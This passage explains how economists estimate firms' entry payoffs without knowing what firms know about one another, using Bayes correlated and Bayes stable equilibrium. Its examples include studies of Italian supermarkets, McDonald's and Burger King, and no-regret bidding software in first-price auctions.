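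Magnolfi and Roncoroni assume only that each firm knows at least its own payoff and the distribution of its rivals' payoffs. What else firms know may differ between firms and between markets. Firms play some Bayes Nash equilibrium, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. The payoffs that fit the data under these assumptions are exactly those for which the observed entry pattern is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. This holds even if firms in different markets play different equilibria, because any average of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

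They used the method to study whether large malls drive out local supermarkets in Italy. Their data covered 484 local grocery markets in the north and centre of the country at the end of 2013. The players were three kinds of supermarket group: cooperatives, independent Italian chains and French multinationals. Each group's profit from entering a market depended on the market's size, whether it had a mall, whether it was in the group's home region, which of the other groups had entered, and a shock that could be correlated across groups. They took the location of malls as given, which they call a strong assumption.

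| Assumption about information | Effect of malls on supermarkets | Effect of rival groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each group knows at least its own payoff | Not significantly different from zero | Large losses possible |
| Each group knows all payoffs | Negative for two of the three groups | Mostly milder losses |
| Each group knows only its own payoff | Negative, precisely estimated | Very weak or even positive |

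The milder losses in the second row match the small example, where assuming too much information made competition look less harmful. The last row makes little economic sense and also depends on the assumption that the groups' shocks are independent.

Contrary to what one would expect, the estimates under the specific assumption did not always lie within those under the weaker one. Sampling error can cause this. So can a false assumption, because the estimation procedure returns the closest-fitting payoffs even when no payoffs fit the data under complete information.

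The study then simulated removing the malls from eight small markets that had a mall but no supermarket. Under complete information, the highest probability that at least two groups would enter rose substantially on average. Under the weak assumption, it might or might not rise. A regulator who relied on the complete-information model would therefore have greatly overstated the case against malls.

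*Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014), an earlier study of grocery stores, splits each firm's shock into a part that all the firms see and a part that only the firm itself sees, and uses the data to estimate how important each part is. This approach includes complete and private information as extreme cases, and it lets the analyst learn something about information as well as payoffs. It excludes many other possibilities, such as one firm knowing more about its rival than the rival knows about it. Grieco found that the more restrictive assumptions could give qualitatively misleading predictions.

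### Learning from what rivals do

Firms in a local market can usually see who else is there. In the small example with private shocks, a firm with a shock of 0.3 enters. If its rival has entered too, the firm loses 0.2 and would close if it could do so cheaply. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, by Paul Koh, therefore considers data on firms that have seen one another's decisions and still don't want to change their own.

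Koh's *Bayes stable equilibrium* makes the recommendations in the obedience test public. Each firm must be willing to follow its own recommendation when it knows every firm's recommendation. Under ordinary obedience, it needs to be willing only on average over its rivals' actions, so the new test is harder to pass and fewer payoffs fit the data.

Rivals' actions can also carry information about the market. The founder of the coffee chain Tully's said that it used to open shops across the street from Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. Suppose that a site is equally likely to earn a chain 1 or lose it 2, that only the first chain knows which, and that neither chain affects the other's profit. Without further information, the second chain expects to lose 0.5 and stays away. If it sees the first chain open a shop, it knows that the site is good and follows. To an observer,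 both chains would seem to choose their sites well.

What firms know at the outset matters a great deal in this framework. If each firm's profit depends only on its own shock and on who enters, a firm that knows its shock and sees its rivals' decisions has nothing left to learn. The test then reduces to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium under complete information. Koh estimated such a game for McDonald's and Burger King in the United States. Under the strong assumptions common in earlier work, there could be no payoffs that fit the data, while with no assumption about information there were too many to be useful. The estimates were informative under an intermediate assumption, that McDonald's knows its own shocks accurately and Burger King may know nothing beyond what it can infer. This assumption seems plausible for a market leader and a follower, though the argument requires decisions to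 be cheap to reverse. If closing a restaurant is expensive, we can infer less about its profits from its staying open.

### Narrowing the bounds

More informative data can narrow the bounds, as can stronger assumptions. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that some markets are so attractive to firm 2 that it always enters, and others so unattractive that it never does. Firm 1 enters half the time in markets where firm 2 never enters, and a quarter of the time in markets where firm 2 always does, since firm 1 then needs a shock above 1/2. The analyst can calculate the loss from competition exactly from these two shares, whatever the firms know about each other's shocks. Firm 1 already knows whether firm 2 will enter, so learning more about firm 2's shock would not change its choice.

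The method requires market characteristics to be unrelated to the firms' shocks, but they may be related to the firms' information. This requirement is weaker than the earlier one for recovering a worker's beliefs from her travel costs, because here the analyst wants to recover only the payoffs.

Real markets seldom vary this much. Magnolfi and Roncoroni simulated entry games in which each firm's own market characteristic took the values −1, 0 and 1, and then −3, 0 and 3. The wider variation made the range of possible losses from competition five to seven times narrower. The correlation between firms' shocks is harder to estimate, since firms may enter the same markets because their costs are similar or because they have the same information. The most useful markets for estimating it look good for one firm and bad for another. If both firms still tend to enter or stay out together, their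 shocks must be correlated.

Further assumptions about information would also narrow the bounds. Magnolfi and Roncoroni let information differ freely between markets with different characteristics. An analyst willing to assume that information is the same in all of them could link these markets as several observed games, as in the earlier section on changed payoffs. However, the calculation grows quickly with the number of linked games. Three firms that each enter or stay out have 8 possible action profiles in one game, 64 in two linked games and more than 16 million in eight.

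### Bidders that learn by trial and error

All these methods assume that players make the best use of what they know. But software now places many bids, and it often adjusts them by simple rules that have *no regret*, meaning that over time no single fixed bid would have earned more on average. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2024) studies the revenue a seller is guaranteed when bidders meet only this standard. The October 2026 version compares this guarantee with the one that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris derived in 2017 for fully rational bidders under any information.

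In one of its examples, two bidders know whether an object is worth 0 or 1 to both of them, and the two values are equally likely. Both bid 0 when it is worth 0 and 1/3 when it is worth 1, and each wins half the time, so each earns 1/6 on average. A bidder who always bid slightly more than 1/3 would also pay that price for the worthless object and could earn no more than 1/6, so the bidders have no regret. But their play fails the obedience test, because a bidder who knows the object is worth 1 could bid slightly above 1/3 and win every time. The seller receives 1/6 on average, whereas ordinary competition between two informed bidders would bring in 1/2.

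With any finite number of no-regret bidders, the seller's guarantee is strictly lower than with fully rational bidders, although the difference disappears as the number of bidders grows. An analyst who applied the obedience test to bids from no-regret software could reject the true values. Lomys and Magnolfi have developed methods for estimating payoffs under the weaker no-regret requirement. Some earlier conclusions still hold for no-regret bidders. For example, the bounds of 2/3 and 4/3 on the average value of a tract still apply because they only compared what bidders earned with what the fixed bids 0 and 1 would have earned.
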